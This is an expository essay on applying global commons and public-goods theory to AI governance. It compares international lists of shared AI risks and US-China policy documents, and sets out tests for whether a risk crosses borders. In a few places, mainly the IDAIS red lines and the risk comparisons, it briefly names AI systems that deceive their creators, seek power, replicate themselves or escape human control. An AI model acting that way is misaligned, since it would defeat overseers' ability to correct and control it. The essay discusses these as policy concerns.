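# Global commons problems in AI governance: which AI risks nations share and how they are studied

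## What a global commons problem is

In a global commons problem, harm or protection reaches every country no matter which one causes it, so each country has a reason to leave the work to others. Climate change is the usual example. A ton of carbon dioxide warms every country wherever it was emitted, and a government that pays to cut emissions shares the benefit with governments that pay nothing. Economists and political scientists have studied such problems since the mid-twentieth century, first in pastures, fisheries and rivers and later in the oceans and the atmosphere.

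More recently, researchers and diplomats have applied the idea to artificial intelligence. Some possible harms from frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) would spread beyond the country whose company built the model. An AI system that escaped its developer's control could hurt people everywhere, and so could a pathogen designed with a model's help. Preventing such an event would protect every country, including those that did nothing to prevent it. Other harms from AI stay mostly inside one country, and governments also treat AI as a contest in which a rival's gain is their own loss. The idea of a commons may therefore fit some AI risks but not others.

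The word "commons" has two established meanings, one from law and one from economics, and writing about AI borrows from both.

### Areas beyond any state's territory

In international law, the global commons are large areas outside every state's jurisdiction. *The planetary commons* (Rockström, Kotzé and colleagues, 2024) lists four: the high seas together with the deep seabed, outer space, Antarctica and, less clearly, the atmosphere. In some cases it is still disputed whether these areas belong to no one or to everyone. Separate treaties govern each area, and those for Antarctica are the most coherent. The regimes share these principles to varying degrees: no state may claim the area as its own, all states have a part in governing it and an equitable share in its benefits, and use must be peaceful.

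The list of commons can grow. In a talk summarized in the Carnegie Endowment's *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (2000), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom argued that modern technology had created new common spaces such as the Internet.

AI fits this legal sense poorly because data centers are in some state's territory and the companies that train models are under some state's jurisdiction. Only the effects can extend beyond a single state's power. Rockström and colleagues address a similar mismatch for the environment by proposing a wider category, "planetary commons", that would include rainforests, permafrost and coral reefs. Many of these lie inside national borders, but every country depends on how they function. This view gives location less weight than dependence, which brings it close to the economists' meaning.

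### Four kinds of goods

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is excludable if its owner or provider can keep others from enjoying it, and rivalrous if one party's use leaves less for everyone else. Paul Samuelson distinguished private from public goods in 1954. James Buchanan added club goods in 1965, and Vincent and Elinor Ostrom added a fourth category in 1977, common-pool resources, which are rivalrous and hard to exclude people from.

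*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a March 2025 paper from Oxford and the Carnegie Endowment by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, gives an example of each kind from world affairs. The table below repeats these examples and adds one from AI.

| Kind of good | Excludable | Rivalrous | World example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private good | Yes | Yes | A cross-border oil reserve | An AI chip |
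| Club good | Yes | No | A satellite network | The parameters of a model whose developer gives copies only to chosen partners |
| Common-pool resource | No | Yes | Ocean fish | The capacity of free websites, which AI companies' data-collecting programs can overload |
| Public good | No | No | The eradication of a disease | A published method for testing whether a model is dangerous |

A chip that is running one laboratory's experiment cannot run another's at the same time. A model's parameters, the numbers that training produces, can be copied without taking anything from the original, though the developer can refuse to share them. The website example is the weakest of the four, since a site's owner can add a password and turn the site into a club good. Excludability and rivalry both come in degrees, and an owner's decision can change them. A developer that releases an open-weight model,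 whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, turns the parameter file from a club good into a public good, although running a large model still takes chips.

A global public good is a benefit that is non-excludable and non-rivalrous across the whole world. For example, once a disease has been eradicated, no country can be at risk from it, and one country's freedom from it does not reduce any other country's.

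### Why shared resources fail and shared protection goes unpaid

The ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the best-known account of how individual decisions ruin a shared resource. *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) is mainly about population growth, but it is remembered for a short parable in which a herdsman decides whether to add one more animal to a pasture open to all. He alone receives the proceeds from selling the animal, so his gain is nearly +1. All the herdsmen share the cost of the overgrazing, so his loss is only a fraction of −1. He therefore adds the animal, and so do all the others.

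Hardin's figures are imprecise, because an extra animal is a loss to the group only if the damage exceeds the gain. In a made-up example, twenty herdsmen share a pasture, and one more animal brings its owner a gain of 1 but does damage of 2, shared equally among them. The owner bears only 0.1 of the damage, so he gains 0.9 while the group loses 1. The damage to the other nineteen is an externality, meaning a harm or benefit that an action has for others.

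Hardin observed that pollution is the same tragedy in reverse, because people put something into the commons instead of taking something out. A factory owner's share of the harm from his waste is smaller than the cost of cleaning it, so he dumps it. Hardin thought that private property, or something like it, could protect a pasture, but air can't be fenced, so he thought coercive laws or taxes were necessary to protect it. A developer that releases a badly tested AI model resembles the factory owner more than the herdsman, because it adds risk to the world and bears only part of it.

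The economist Mancur Olson looked at the problem in terms of contributions. His 1965 book *The Logic of Collective Action* disputed the assumption that people with a common interest will act on it. His dictionary entry *collective action* (Olson, 2008) restates the argument that when there are many beneficiaries, each one gains whether or not he takes part, and no one's effort alone is enough to secure the result. Each therefore has reason to free ride, that is, to benefit from protection that others provide. If everyone free rides, no one provides the protection (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Free Rider Problem*).

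Suppose a safety measure costs 4 and is worth 1 to each of ten countries. Together they would gain 10 at a cost of 4, but a country that paid alone would lose 3, so none does. If five countries split the cost, each would pay 0.8 and come out 0.2 ahead, even if the other five paid nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about subgroups in general, and adds that the smaller group has its own free-rider problem. In this example, each of the five would rather be one of the countries that benefit without paying.

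The result changes when countries differ in size. If one large country gains 5.5 from the measure and the other nine gain 0.5 each, the large country will pay the full cost of 4 and keep a surplus of 1.5. Olson called this the "exploitation of the great by the small". Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might likewise pay for AI safety out of self-interest, but warn that powers acting separately may also speed up the race between them. The arithmetic assumes that a single payment protects everyone. Paying alone achieves much less in a weakest-link problem, where protection depends on the least careful party.

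### What Ostrom found, and what states lack

Hardin argued that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all". Ostrom spent much of her career comparing that prediction with the behavior of people who shared pastures, forests and irrigation canals. In *Revisiting the Commons*, a 1999 review in *Science*, Ostrom, Burger and colleagues concluded that such tragedies are "real, but not inevitable".

One of their cases is the grassland that runs across southern Siberia, Mongolia and northern China. Russia and China both imposed state-owned collectives with permanent settlements, and China later divided its pasture among households. Mongolia let herders keep their traditional group ownership and move between seasonal pastures. About three-quarters of the Russian section had degraded, compared with more than a third of the Chinese section and a tenth of the Mongolian section. Hardin had offered state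 control and private property as remedies and expected group ownership to fail, but both remedies were associated with more degradation than group ownership was.

A comparison of irrigation systems in Nepal supports the same conclusion. In 97 farmer-owned systems, land at the far end of the canals reached a cropping intensity of 237 percent, where 100 percent means full use of the land for one season. In 21 government-owned systems, the figure was 182 percent, even though the government had built with concrete and steel while the farmers used mud, stone and timber. The difference remained after researchers controlled for system size, the slope of the land, differences in farmers' incomes and other sources of water, but because this is a field comparison, the systems may still differ in ways no one measured.

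Hardin later narrowed the claim in a reference article for Econlib, *The Tragedy of the Commons*, writing that an "unmanaged commons" ends in ruin.

Ostrom and colleagues start from the fact that users of a shared resource differ in their willingness to cooperate. Some never cooperate. Others will if they have some assurance that free riders will not exploit them, and a few will go first in the hope that others reciprocate. If not too many people refuse to cooperate at the outset, and if people can recognize one another and build reputations, cooperation can hold and even spread. But goodwill is often not enough, so users or outside authorities also have to limit who may use the resource and how much, watch for violations, and punish them.

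Ostrom's 1990 book *Governing the Commons* set out eight regularities in the arrangements that had lasted:

- clear boundaries around the resource and its users
- rules that suit local conditions
- a say for most users in making the rules
- monitors who answer to the users
- penalties that start small and grow with repeated offenses
- cheap ways of settling disputes
- outside authorities that let users make their own rules
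- nested layers of organization for larger systems

In *Design principles for global commons*, the psychologist Paul Stern (2011) found that most of these conditions also apply to the whole planet and to the risks of new technologies, with changes, but are much harder to meet there. He dropped the condition of clear boundaries because everyone shares the climate. For frontier AI, a boundary might be a list of the organizations able to build such models. That list is short, but each open-weight release lets more people modify and run a capable model without anyone's permission.

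Stern thinks monitoring matters as much among states as in a village, but is harder. The heaviest users of a resource know most about what they take and have a reason to underreport it. Monitoring also has to cover the whole world, or the damaging activity moves to places that aren't monitored. Both difficulties apply to AI companies, which know more about their models than any outsider does and can move some of their work abroad. A government that wanted to inspect a rival country's laboratory would also be asking to see things the rival regards as secrets.

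Repeated contact is the condition on which AI compares best with other global problems. By Stern's count, a local commons has tens to a few thousand users, most of whom share a culture and institutions, while a global one has millions or billions. A handful of companies in very few countries develop frontier AI, so the number of developers is closer to that of users in a local commons. The governments of those countries also meet often. But villagers who share an irrigation canal all depend on the same water, and those who overuse it live with the consequences. Most countries exposed to a disaster from frontier AI have no part in building it and little influence over those who do.

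Ostrom and colleagues name two further obstacles at the global level. Treaties bind only the states that consent to them, so a government can hold out for special privileges before it joins. There is also only one globe to experiment with, whereas a village can try a rule, see it fail, and copy a neighbor whose rule worked. Trial and error is a bad method for dealing with AI accidents that would be impossible to reverse. Stern added principles to the list partly because it is so hard to learn from experience at this scale. They include investing in science and designing institutions with the expectation that their rules will be revised.

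### Three claims about AI as a commons

People who connect AI with the commons may mean that AI safety is a global public good, that the knowledge needed for safety is a global public good, or that AI itself, along with its data and computing power, should be governed in common. They often don't separate these three claims.

In the claim about safety, the good is an outcome, a low chance of an AI disaster that crosses borders. This fits the economic definition well. If a dangerous system never escapes its developer's control, people in every country benefit, and one person's safety does not reduce anyone else's. The definition fits less well when the harm is local. A biased hiring program in one country harms applicants there, and correcting it does little for anyone abroad. Blomquist and colleagues include bias and privacy violations in "AI safety", so the claim fits some of the risks they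 cover better than others.

Knowledge about safety is not rivalrous, because a laboratory in London can adopt a testing method without making it less useful to a laboratory in Beijing. The owner of a finding can make it excludable by keeping it secret or patenting it. Blomquist and colleagues expect such restrictions to be temporary, because AI researchers have traditionally published in the open. That may be too hopeful for some of the most valuable findings. Blomquist and colleagues acknowledge that methods that make a model more reliable often make it more capable too, and a government may not want a competitor to have them. Applying the knowledge also takes computing power, money and skilled people, which are both excludable and rivalrous, so a country with every published paper may still be unable to use them.

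*Aligning AI Governance Globally* (Gill, 2021) proposes governing AI itself as a commons. Countries would treat data and AI somewhat as they treat outer space and the oceans, with common benchmarks and shared infrastructure that gives researchers in poorer countries access to computing power. Gill is concerned about waste as well as misuse. Laboratories run about 3.6 billion blood counts a year, and machines erase much of the resulting data, which might have contained early signs of an epidemic. Unlike Hardin's overgrazed pasture, such data is used too little.

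As a description of what AI is, this third claim fits the economic definition badly. The owner of a chip can decline to sell it, and a developer can keep a model on its own servers. Governments can withhold both from whole countries, and Blomquist and colleagues cite the Biden administration's moves in January 2025 to restrict transfers of AI technology abroad. Nobody could withhold a stable climate from a country. Open-weight models are the main exception, but only because their developers chose to release them.

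Gill's argument is better read as a proposal about ownership. Ostrom and colleagues distinguish the nature of a resource from the property rights people attach to it. A group can choose to own an excludable good together, as farmers do when they buy a tractor jointly, and countries could pool chips in the same way. The case for doing so would have to rest on fairness or the gains from sharing, not on free riding, since the pool's members could exclude anyone who did not pay. Common access to AI may even reduce safety, because the risk to everyone rises if powerful models spread widely and some recipients are careless.

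In writing about AI, "commons problem" usually refers to too few parties contributing to safety, rather than too many using a shared resource. Ostrom and colleagues recognize both taking too much from a shared resource and contributing too little to its upkeep as free riding. The remedies differ because an overfished sea needs limits on the catch, while underprovided safety needs someone to do the work and bear the cost, including the cost of holding back. For example, a company that delays a release for more testing gives up sales, while much of the benefit goes to people who will never be its customers.

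## Which AI risks have been proposed as shared, and by whom

Since 2024, several groups of scientists, officials and scholars have published lists of AI risks that they think all countries share. The groups relied heavily on the judgment of invited experts. They disagree mainly about whether to count only catastrophes or also slower and more local harms.

### Lists limited to catastrophe

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring leading Chinese and Western computer scientists together to discuss the dangers of advanced AI. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels likens them to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War began discussing nuclear weapons in 1957. The third meeting took place in Venice in September 2024. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all Turing Award winners, took part. So did governance scholars such as Xue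 Lan of Tsinghua University, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The group spent its first day discussing the nature of the risks and ways to counter them. Tsinghua AIR, an AI institute at the university, reports that the group's statement grew out of these sessions.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) names two risks, malicious use and a possibly irreversible loss of control over AI systems. The signatories wrote that either could be catastrophic "for all of humanity", and concluded that AI safety is therefore a global public good. For more detail they pointed to the "red lines" from their previous meeting, in Beijing. As Gardels summarizes them, these rule out systems that replicate or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of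 mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The signatories also asked governments to cooperate on safety research and keep it separate from the competition over capabilities.

The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank headed by Sundeep Waslekar, published a longer list in July 2026 in a report called *The Essential Convergence*. The group consulted experts in several regions. It also looked for risks that policy documents and scientific warnings from around the world had in common, according to ICT4Peace, a foundation that co-hosted the launch. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), in its 2026 announcement of the report, describes the extreme risks as universal, irreversible, unpredictable and potentially catastrophic.

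It arrived at four risks:

- cyber escalation, including attacks on critical infrastructure and the probing of nuclear command systems
- help for terrorists or others who want to make biological or chemical weapons
- persuasion and manipulation on a scale that earlier propaganda could not reach
- highly autonomous systems that their operators cannot reliably predict or control

GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article first published by Forbes, presents these as risks that "nobody disputes", but a few lines later calls the fourth "the most debated". Its evidence of agreement is mostly rules and official statements. China and the United Arab Emirates have published frameworks for frontier risks, and Brazil and South Korea have passed laws. In May 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington and Beijing would set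 up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. This is good evidence that governments are worried about some of the same things, but weaker evidence that the harms would be universal, because the risks were described as universal from the start.

### Lists that include slower and more local harms

The United Nations took a much wider view. Its secretary-general set up a High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023, and the United Nations chose the body's 39 members, from 33 countries, out of more than 2,000 nominations. More than 2,000 people took part in the consultations, by the United Nations' count, and organizations and individuals sent over 250 written submissions.

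In the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the advisory body called a complete and permanent list of AI risks "a fool's errand". It instead grouped risks by whether they might harm individuals, politics and society, the economy or the environment. These risks include lethal autonomous weapons, lost privacy, fake news, unstable financial systems, concentrated power, heavy use of energy and water, and the underuse of AI. The body included harms that could occur in many countries, whether or not a harm in one country would reach the others.

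It also commissioned a survey of 348 experts from 68 countries in May 2024. The experts rated their concern that each of 14 kinds of harm would become substantially worse or more widespread in the next 18 months. Damage to the integrity of information ranked first, with 78 percent concerned or very concerned. The figure was 75 percent for states' use of AI in armed conflict, 74 percent for inequalities arising from control over the technology, and 72 percent for malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors. Fewer than half were that concerned about unintended autonomous actions by AI systems, the item closest to loss of control. The short time horizon probably lowered that figure, since someone who expected loss of control in 2030 could report little concern about the next 18 months.

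The climate researcher Creutzig and eight co-authors went further in treating AI as a commons in *Governing artificial intelligence for planetary health* (Creutzig, Denton and colleagues, 2026), published in *The Lancet Planetary Health*. They classify the risks of AI into social, planetary and safety domains and argue that these feed back on one another. They trace the problems partly to the pursuit of monopoly power over AI and to a media environment full of AI. They recommend limits on agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own), incentives for social media algorithms that reduce polarization, and regulation of data, energy and computing power. If the domains do interact, a treaty on catastrophes alone would miss some of their causes. But calling AI as a whole a commons makes it hard to tell which of its harms need every country to act and which a single government could deal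 with.

The March 2025 paper from Oxford and the Carnegie Endowment falls between the narrow and the wide lists. Its 16 co-authors, Blomquist and colleagues, include scholars at Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities. They compared four earlier documents: the Venice statement; the UN report; the Manhattan Declaration, which 21 researchers and policy specialists signed in September 2024; and a Chinese report on AI safety as a global public good, released at a conference in Shanghai in July 2024.

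The shared good differed from document to document. The scientists in Venice stressed technical safety, and the Manhattan signatories stressed scientific understanding. The Chinese report was about the ability to govern AI, and the UN body added the infrastructure that poorer countries need to develop AI. Participants in a December 2024 workshop suggested three more framings: human agency, a common stock of safety knowledge, and AI systems that serve humanity's interests. Blomquist and colleagues did not choose among these seven framings.

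From these framings they derived four examples of "borderless risks" that everyone faces:

- loss of meaningful human agency and autonomy
- systemic failures in infrastructure that depends on AI
- catastrophic incidents from uncontrolled AI systems
- governance failures in managing powerful AI capabilities

The last of these, bad governance, differs from the others because it is a reason that other harms go unprevented, and it is hard to say what harm it would do if the technology were safe. The list omits deliberate misuse, although the paper's definition of AI safety covers it. Blomquist and colleagues offered the list to start a discussion and did not claim it was complete.

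### What American and Chinese documents mention

A risk can appear in an international statement without getting much attention from the governments that matter most. Two studies looked for common ground in what Americans and Chinese had themselves written or said.

Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements by officials and by experts likely to advise them. They searched for Chinese statements using the usual term for artificial general intelligence (AI with broad human-level abilities), then added terms they found in the results, such as "existential risk" and "alignment". They found people in both countries who worried about AI systems escaping human control and about an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. One Chinese standards committee, TC260, told companies to be cautious about models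 that can deceive humans, replicate themselves or modify themselves. Chinese statements also included concerns about AI output that violates "core Socialist values", which had no American counterpart.

The study shows that such concerns existed in both countries in 2024, but not how common they were. Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, and they did not try to be systematic. One of the statements they count as American is Senate testimony by Bengio, who works in Montreal.

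For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues gathered 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in April 2024 and extracted 430 quotations about risks and ways of governing them. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country told its own people. They graded the overlap between the two countries on each risk as strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if there were important differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

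Overlap was strong only on unreliable systems and users' lack of information about the systems they deal with. It was moderate on bias, cybersecurity, systems that fail under unusual conditions, systems whose workings nobody can explain, and "dangerous capabilities". Privacy was the only risk with weak overlap.

The dangerous capabilities category covers most of the risks on the catastrophe lists, and American and Chinese documents agreed on some of these more than others. Both discussed biological and chemical weapons, though Chinese documents did so less often, and TC260 included the subject in one draft of a standard but removed it from a later one. American documents discussed self-replication and evasion of human oversight far more than Chinese ones did. Chinese documents contained little about persuasion as a dangerous capability, although Chinese regulators have long worried about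 algorithms that can mobilize the public.

The US executive branch supplied 161 of the 189 American quotations in the sample, many of them from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which has since been rescinded. Companies supplied nearly half of the Chinese quotations. Some of the apparent differences between the two countries may therefore be differences between government and industry.

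### Which risks recur

The table compares the five lists. It counts only risks in each list's main statement, classification or summary, so a "no" does not mean the authors reject the risk.

| Risk | IDAIS | United Nations | Blomquist and colleagues | Creutzig and colleagues | Strategic Foresight Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part, through limits on agentic AI | Yes |
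| Malicious use, including weapons and cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Manipulation and false information | No | Yes | In part, as loss of agency | Yes | Yes |
| Failure of infrastructure or finance | No | Yes | Yes | No | In part, through cyberattack |
| Concentrated power and inequality | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Environmental damage | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bias and discrimination | No | Yes | No | No | No |

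Loss of control is the only risk that appears at least in part on all five lists. Malicious use and manipulation appear on the next most lists. The UN column is "yes" for every risk because the advisory body aimed to be broad, so a risk that appears only there has little support as a shared risk.

### What agreement on a list proves

The groups behind the five lists overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had reached the same conclusion independently. Counting the lists separately would count some people's opinions several times. Blomquist and colleagues could draw on the Venice statement and the UN report, and two of their co-authors, Kai Jia and Jing Zhao, also helped write the Chinese report in their comparison. Bengio attended the Venice meeting, put forward the Manhattan Declaration, and appears in Wasil and Durgin's collection, which also quotes earlier IDAIS statements.

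People can also use the same name for a risk and mean different things by it. Siddiqui and colleagues found that a Chinese state-linked institute tested models for information about hazardous chemicals, but classed this as illegal content, along with gambling and pornography. Biden's order addressed how much AI would add to what a weapon-maker could already do with the internet. A model could pass the Chinese test by refusing to name certain chemicals and still give real help to someone who phrased the request differently.

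A more basic problem is that many countries can share a worry about harms that stay local, such as those from a biased hiring program. The two risks on which Siddiqui and colleagues found strong overlap are mostly local. An unreliable AI product harms the people who use it, and their own government can regulate its sale. The risks that could cross borders on their own, such as an engineered pathogen or an uncontrolled system, were in a category with only moderate overlap. Siddiqui and colleagues warn that common ground does not show where dialogue would be most valuable.

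A list of proposed shared risks is useful mainly for choosing which risks to examine. Experts can't determine by vote whether harm from a given risk would reach every country, because that depends on how the harm comes about.

### The argument that states compete to define AI risk

In the Inquirer's *AI's greatest risk* (2025), an associate professor at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy offers a more skeptical explanation for the lists. The professor asks why experts keep agreeing on shared dangers at conferences while their countries go straight back to competing, and suggests that defining AI risk has become part of the competition.

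According to this argument, the dangers of AI are harder to establish than those of nuclear weapons, which have a measurable blast and fallout, or climate change, which has measurable indicators. No one can yet show conclusively whether the greatest danger from AI is unemployment, discrimination, a takeover by superintelligent machines or something nobody has thought of, so governments can favor the definition that suits them. On this account, American talk of existential risk from frontier models makes US companies indispensable partners in controlling it. European talk of trustworthy AI gives an advantage to Europe, which has experience as a regulator. China would be using a supposedly neutral economic term as a diplomatic tool when it calls AI safety a global public good, because the claim challenges Western dominance over the rules.

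This argument has some merit. Scientific uncertainty does leave room for political choice, and Siddiqui and colleagues found more disagreement in documents for domestic audiences than the joint statements would suggest. But the article infers governments' motives from how convenient certain positions would be, without showing that governments adopted them for that reason. Its picture of the United States was also out of date by September 2025. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the second Trump administration avoided the word "safety", and that Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing" about it. It would be odd for the American government to drop talk of existential risk if that talk served American interests as well as the article suggests.

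The labeling of risks also does not follow national lines very closely. Chinese scientists and a Chinese standards committee raised self-replication and deception, which the article would lead readers to expect mainly from Americans. Western scientists in Venice signed a statement calling AI safety a global public good. Concordia AI, a social enterprise with offices in Beijing and Singapore, concluded from a workshop in Singapore that perceptions of AI risk around the world are "fundamentally compatible", though institutions affect which risks each region emphasizes. Concordia AI promotes international cooperation, so it has a stake in that conclusion, but the documents mostly support it.

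Even if a government names a risk for selfish reasons, the risk may be real. The article does not reject cooperation. It proposes giving up on a single framework, accepting that countries see the risks differently, and letting them try competing ways of governing AI. That could work well for harms that stay inside one country. It is less suited to a pathogen or an uncontrolled system because, as Ostrom pointed out, there is only one globe to experiment with.

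### Who writes the lists and who pays for the rules

Many countries without frontier AI also had little say in how others defined its risks. The UN advisory body looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which governments acknowledged risks from frontier AI. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven. Another 118 countries had joined none, including 48 of the 54 in the UN's African group. All 29 countries in the Western group had joined at least one.

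Blomquist and colleagues describe what such countries might fear. In climate negotiations, critics have argued that apparently neutral frameworks let powerful states impose equal duties for a problem mostly caused by a few of them. Developing countries also feared that limits on emissions would hold back their industries. Talk of global responsibility for AI could similarly draw attention away from the companies and governments that create most of the risk, and safety rules could delay developing countries' access to useful systems. The Venice signatories' proposal to make market access depend on compliance with global standards could have this effect, because a country with few AI specialists might be unable to meet the standards even if it wanted to.

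One reply is that people in these countries also worry about the catastrophic risks. In the UN survey, experts from outside the Western group rated their concern about unintended autonomous actions at 3.28 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.95 among Western experts. They were more concerned than Western experts about 12 of the 14 harms. This counts against the idea that loss of control is mainly a concern of rich countries. But the UN recruited respondents through its own networks and referrals, and 38 of the 173 non-Western experts lived in Western countries. The non-Western experts were also more worried about inaccurate information in critical fields such as medicine and about companies using AI in ways that harm customers, both of which a list of only catastrophes would leave out.

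According to the GCSP article, South Korea and China apply extra scrutiny to models whose training reaches around 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and a draft bill in the US Congress would set a comparable threshold. Training on that scale is very expensive, so the direct costs of such rules would fall mainly on large developers in rich countries and China. Poorer countries would still be affected indirectly if developers raised their prices or released models later. Blomquist and colleagues reject the argument that safe AI will eventually make every economy so much richer that these effects won't matter. They say countries that have no part in writing the rules now may miss both the near-term benefits and the chance to change the rules later.

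Participation has grown since 2024, but not enough to answer the objection. The advisory panel for the second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, had nominees from more than 30 countries and international organizations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. In a discussion summarized in Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, Eileen Donahoe cited that report and the Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities, as evidence that countries without frontier AI can help shape safety work. The UN General Assembly has also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia chaired its 2026 meeting in Geneva, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

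More seats at meetings would help settle who defines the risks, but not who pays to reduce them. The UN climate convention addressed who pays through the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all countries share a duty but do not all owe the same effort. For AI, this could mean that countries with frontier developers pay for most of the testing and help other countries build the expertise to check the results.

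## How to test whether an AI risk is shared

To find out whether countries share a risk, one has to trace the path from the people who cause the harm to the people it hurts. Five questions cover most of that path:

1. Who is exposed?
2. Can a country protect itself alone?
3. Where can the harm start?
4. Whose effort lowers the risk?
5. Would activity moving abroad undercut national rules?

If other countries are exposed and cannot protect themselves alone, the risk is a global commons problem. The remaining answers show which countries would have to act and whether they would need an agreement to do it.

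### Who is exposed?

The evidence that a risk is shared is a mechanism, a series of steps by which an event in one country injures people in another. Past pandemics have made these steps familiar for contagious pathogens. For AI, one route is the supply of software. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, point out that a small number of models, mostly from the United States and China, underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education that affect billions of people. A fault in one model can spread to everything built on it, so a hospital in a country with no AI industry may be exposed through software it bought.

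Counting the countries where a harm occurs does not show whether the risk is shared, because a local harm such as biased hiring can occur in every country. Fake intimate images are also a local harm when the company, the offender and the victim are all under one country's law.

Sympathizing with the victims of a risk does not expose outsiders to it either. Barrett argued in *Why Cooperate?* (2007) that protecting human rights is a global public good because people everywhere suffer when they sympathize with the victims of abuse. In a review of the book, Anomaly (2009) replied that if knowing about abuse is what harms outsiders, covering up a massacre would protect them just as well as preventing it, and might be cheaper. By the same reasoning, people may have good grounds to oppose AI surveillance in a distant country, but their dismay does not make it a shared risk.

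### Can a country protect itself alone?

When only some countries have adopted a protection, comparing their results can show whether a country can protect itself alone. If a country that audits automated lending has less discrimination than similar countries that don't, the audits work without other countries' help. No such comparison is possible for a catastrophe that has never happened, so one has to list the defenses a country could put up by itself and ask how each might fail. Closing the borders might delay a pandemic, but a few infected travelers would be enough to bring the disease in. A ban on a dangerous model binds only people under the country's own law, and the attacker may live elsewhere.

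Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) apply this reasoning to Britain in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*. They argue that a British law on frontier AI must have an international scope because developers are scattered around the world and models and their effects cross borders easily. That is a good argument about harms that begin abroad, but it does not show that every domestic defense would fail, since Britain could make its hospitals and power grid harder to attack whatever other countries did.

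Many risks are partly shared. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country faces a 2% chance of an engineered pandemic that would kill a million of its people, an expected loss of 20,000 lives. If domestic vaccine production would halve the deaths, the country can prevent 10,000 expected deaths by itself. Preventing the rest requires lowering the 2% chance, which also depends on other countries. The government might not build the vaccine plant if it treated the risk as wholly shared, and would fail to address the other 10,000 expected deaths if it treated the risk as purely national.

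### Where can the harm start?

Two risks from the same model can differ in where the harm can start. Harm from a system that escapes during training can start only where someone is able to train such a system, while harm from misuse of the finished model can start wherever a person can reach it online or run a copy.

For training, the relevant evidence is about money, chips and developers. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a state-of-the-art model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and report that costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Of the 2024 models that the research organization Epoch AI classed as notable, 64.5 percent came from the United States and 24.2 percent from China. These shares are only a rough guide to where a catastrophe could begin, because a model can qualify as notable just by being widely cited. The location of computing hardware is another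 guide. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins study which states have AI computing capacity on their territory, because those states can regulate its use.

Testing whether a misuse risk is shared requires knowing whether the model's parameters are public, how well the developer guards them if they are not, and how much hardware is needed to run a copy. A company may train a model in one country and run it in a second for a user in a third, who releases a pathogen in a fourth. Each government can interrupt only the steps within its reach. It is therefore a mistake, though a common one, to locate the risk only where the developer has its headquarters.

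The answer can also go out of date quickly, since a theft or an open-weight release can add many new starting points in a day. Bengio and colleagues note that better open models and early experiments with decentralized training may also give more people access to the technology, though more gradually.

### Whose effort lowers the risk?

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the smallest or the largest contribution can determine how much of a public good everyone has. Economists had assumed that the amount was the sum of all contributions. Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the three cases with the defense of a city. The strength of a wall may depend on the total work of its builders. If the wall varies in height, the attackers' chances depend on its lowest point. If the city has several walls, only the highest one matters.

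In the made-up example below, three countries each put 6 units of effort into some protection and a fourth puts in 2.

| Type of problem | Protection now | After one more unit from a country at 6 | After one more unit from the country at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate-effort (the sum counts) | 20 | 21 | 21 |
| Weakest-link (the smallest counts) | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Best-shot (the largest counts) | 6 | 7 | 6 |

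Hirshleifer found that, compared with aggregate-effort problems, weakest-link problems suffer less from too little protection and best-shot problems suffer more. In a weakest-link problem, a country that cuts its effort can lower its own protection too, so it cannot rely on the others. In a best-shot problem, one success is enough for everyone, so each country has reason to wait for someone else. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested these predictions in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, using experiments in which people decided in turn how much to contribute. The results strongly confirmed the theory for all three types.

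The favorable result for weakest-link problems holds only if the parties have similar costs and similar amounts at stake. Varian shows that when they differ, reliability depends on the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost. Adding a party also makes a weakest-link system less reliable on average, because the newcomer may have a lower ratio than anyone already there. In an aggregate-effort problem, a newcomer tends to help because it may be able to do the work at lower cost. If an AI risk is a weakest-link problem, a developer with little to lose from a disaster, or a government that cannot afford inspectors, could therefore limit everyone's safety even if all the others were careful.

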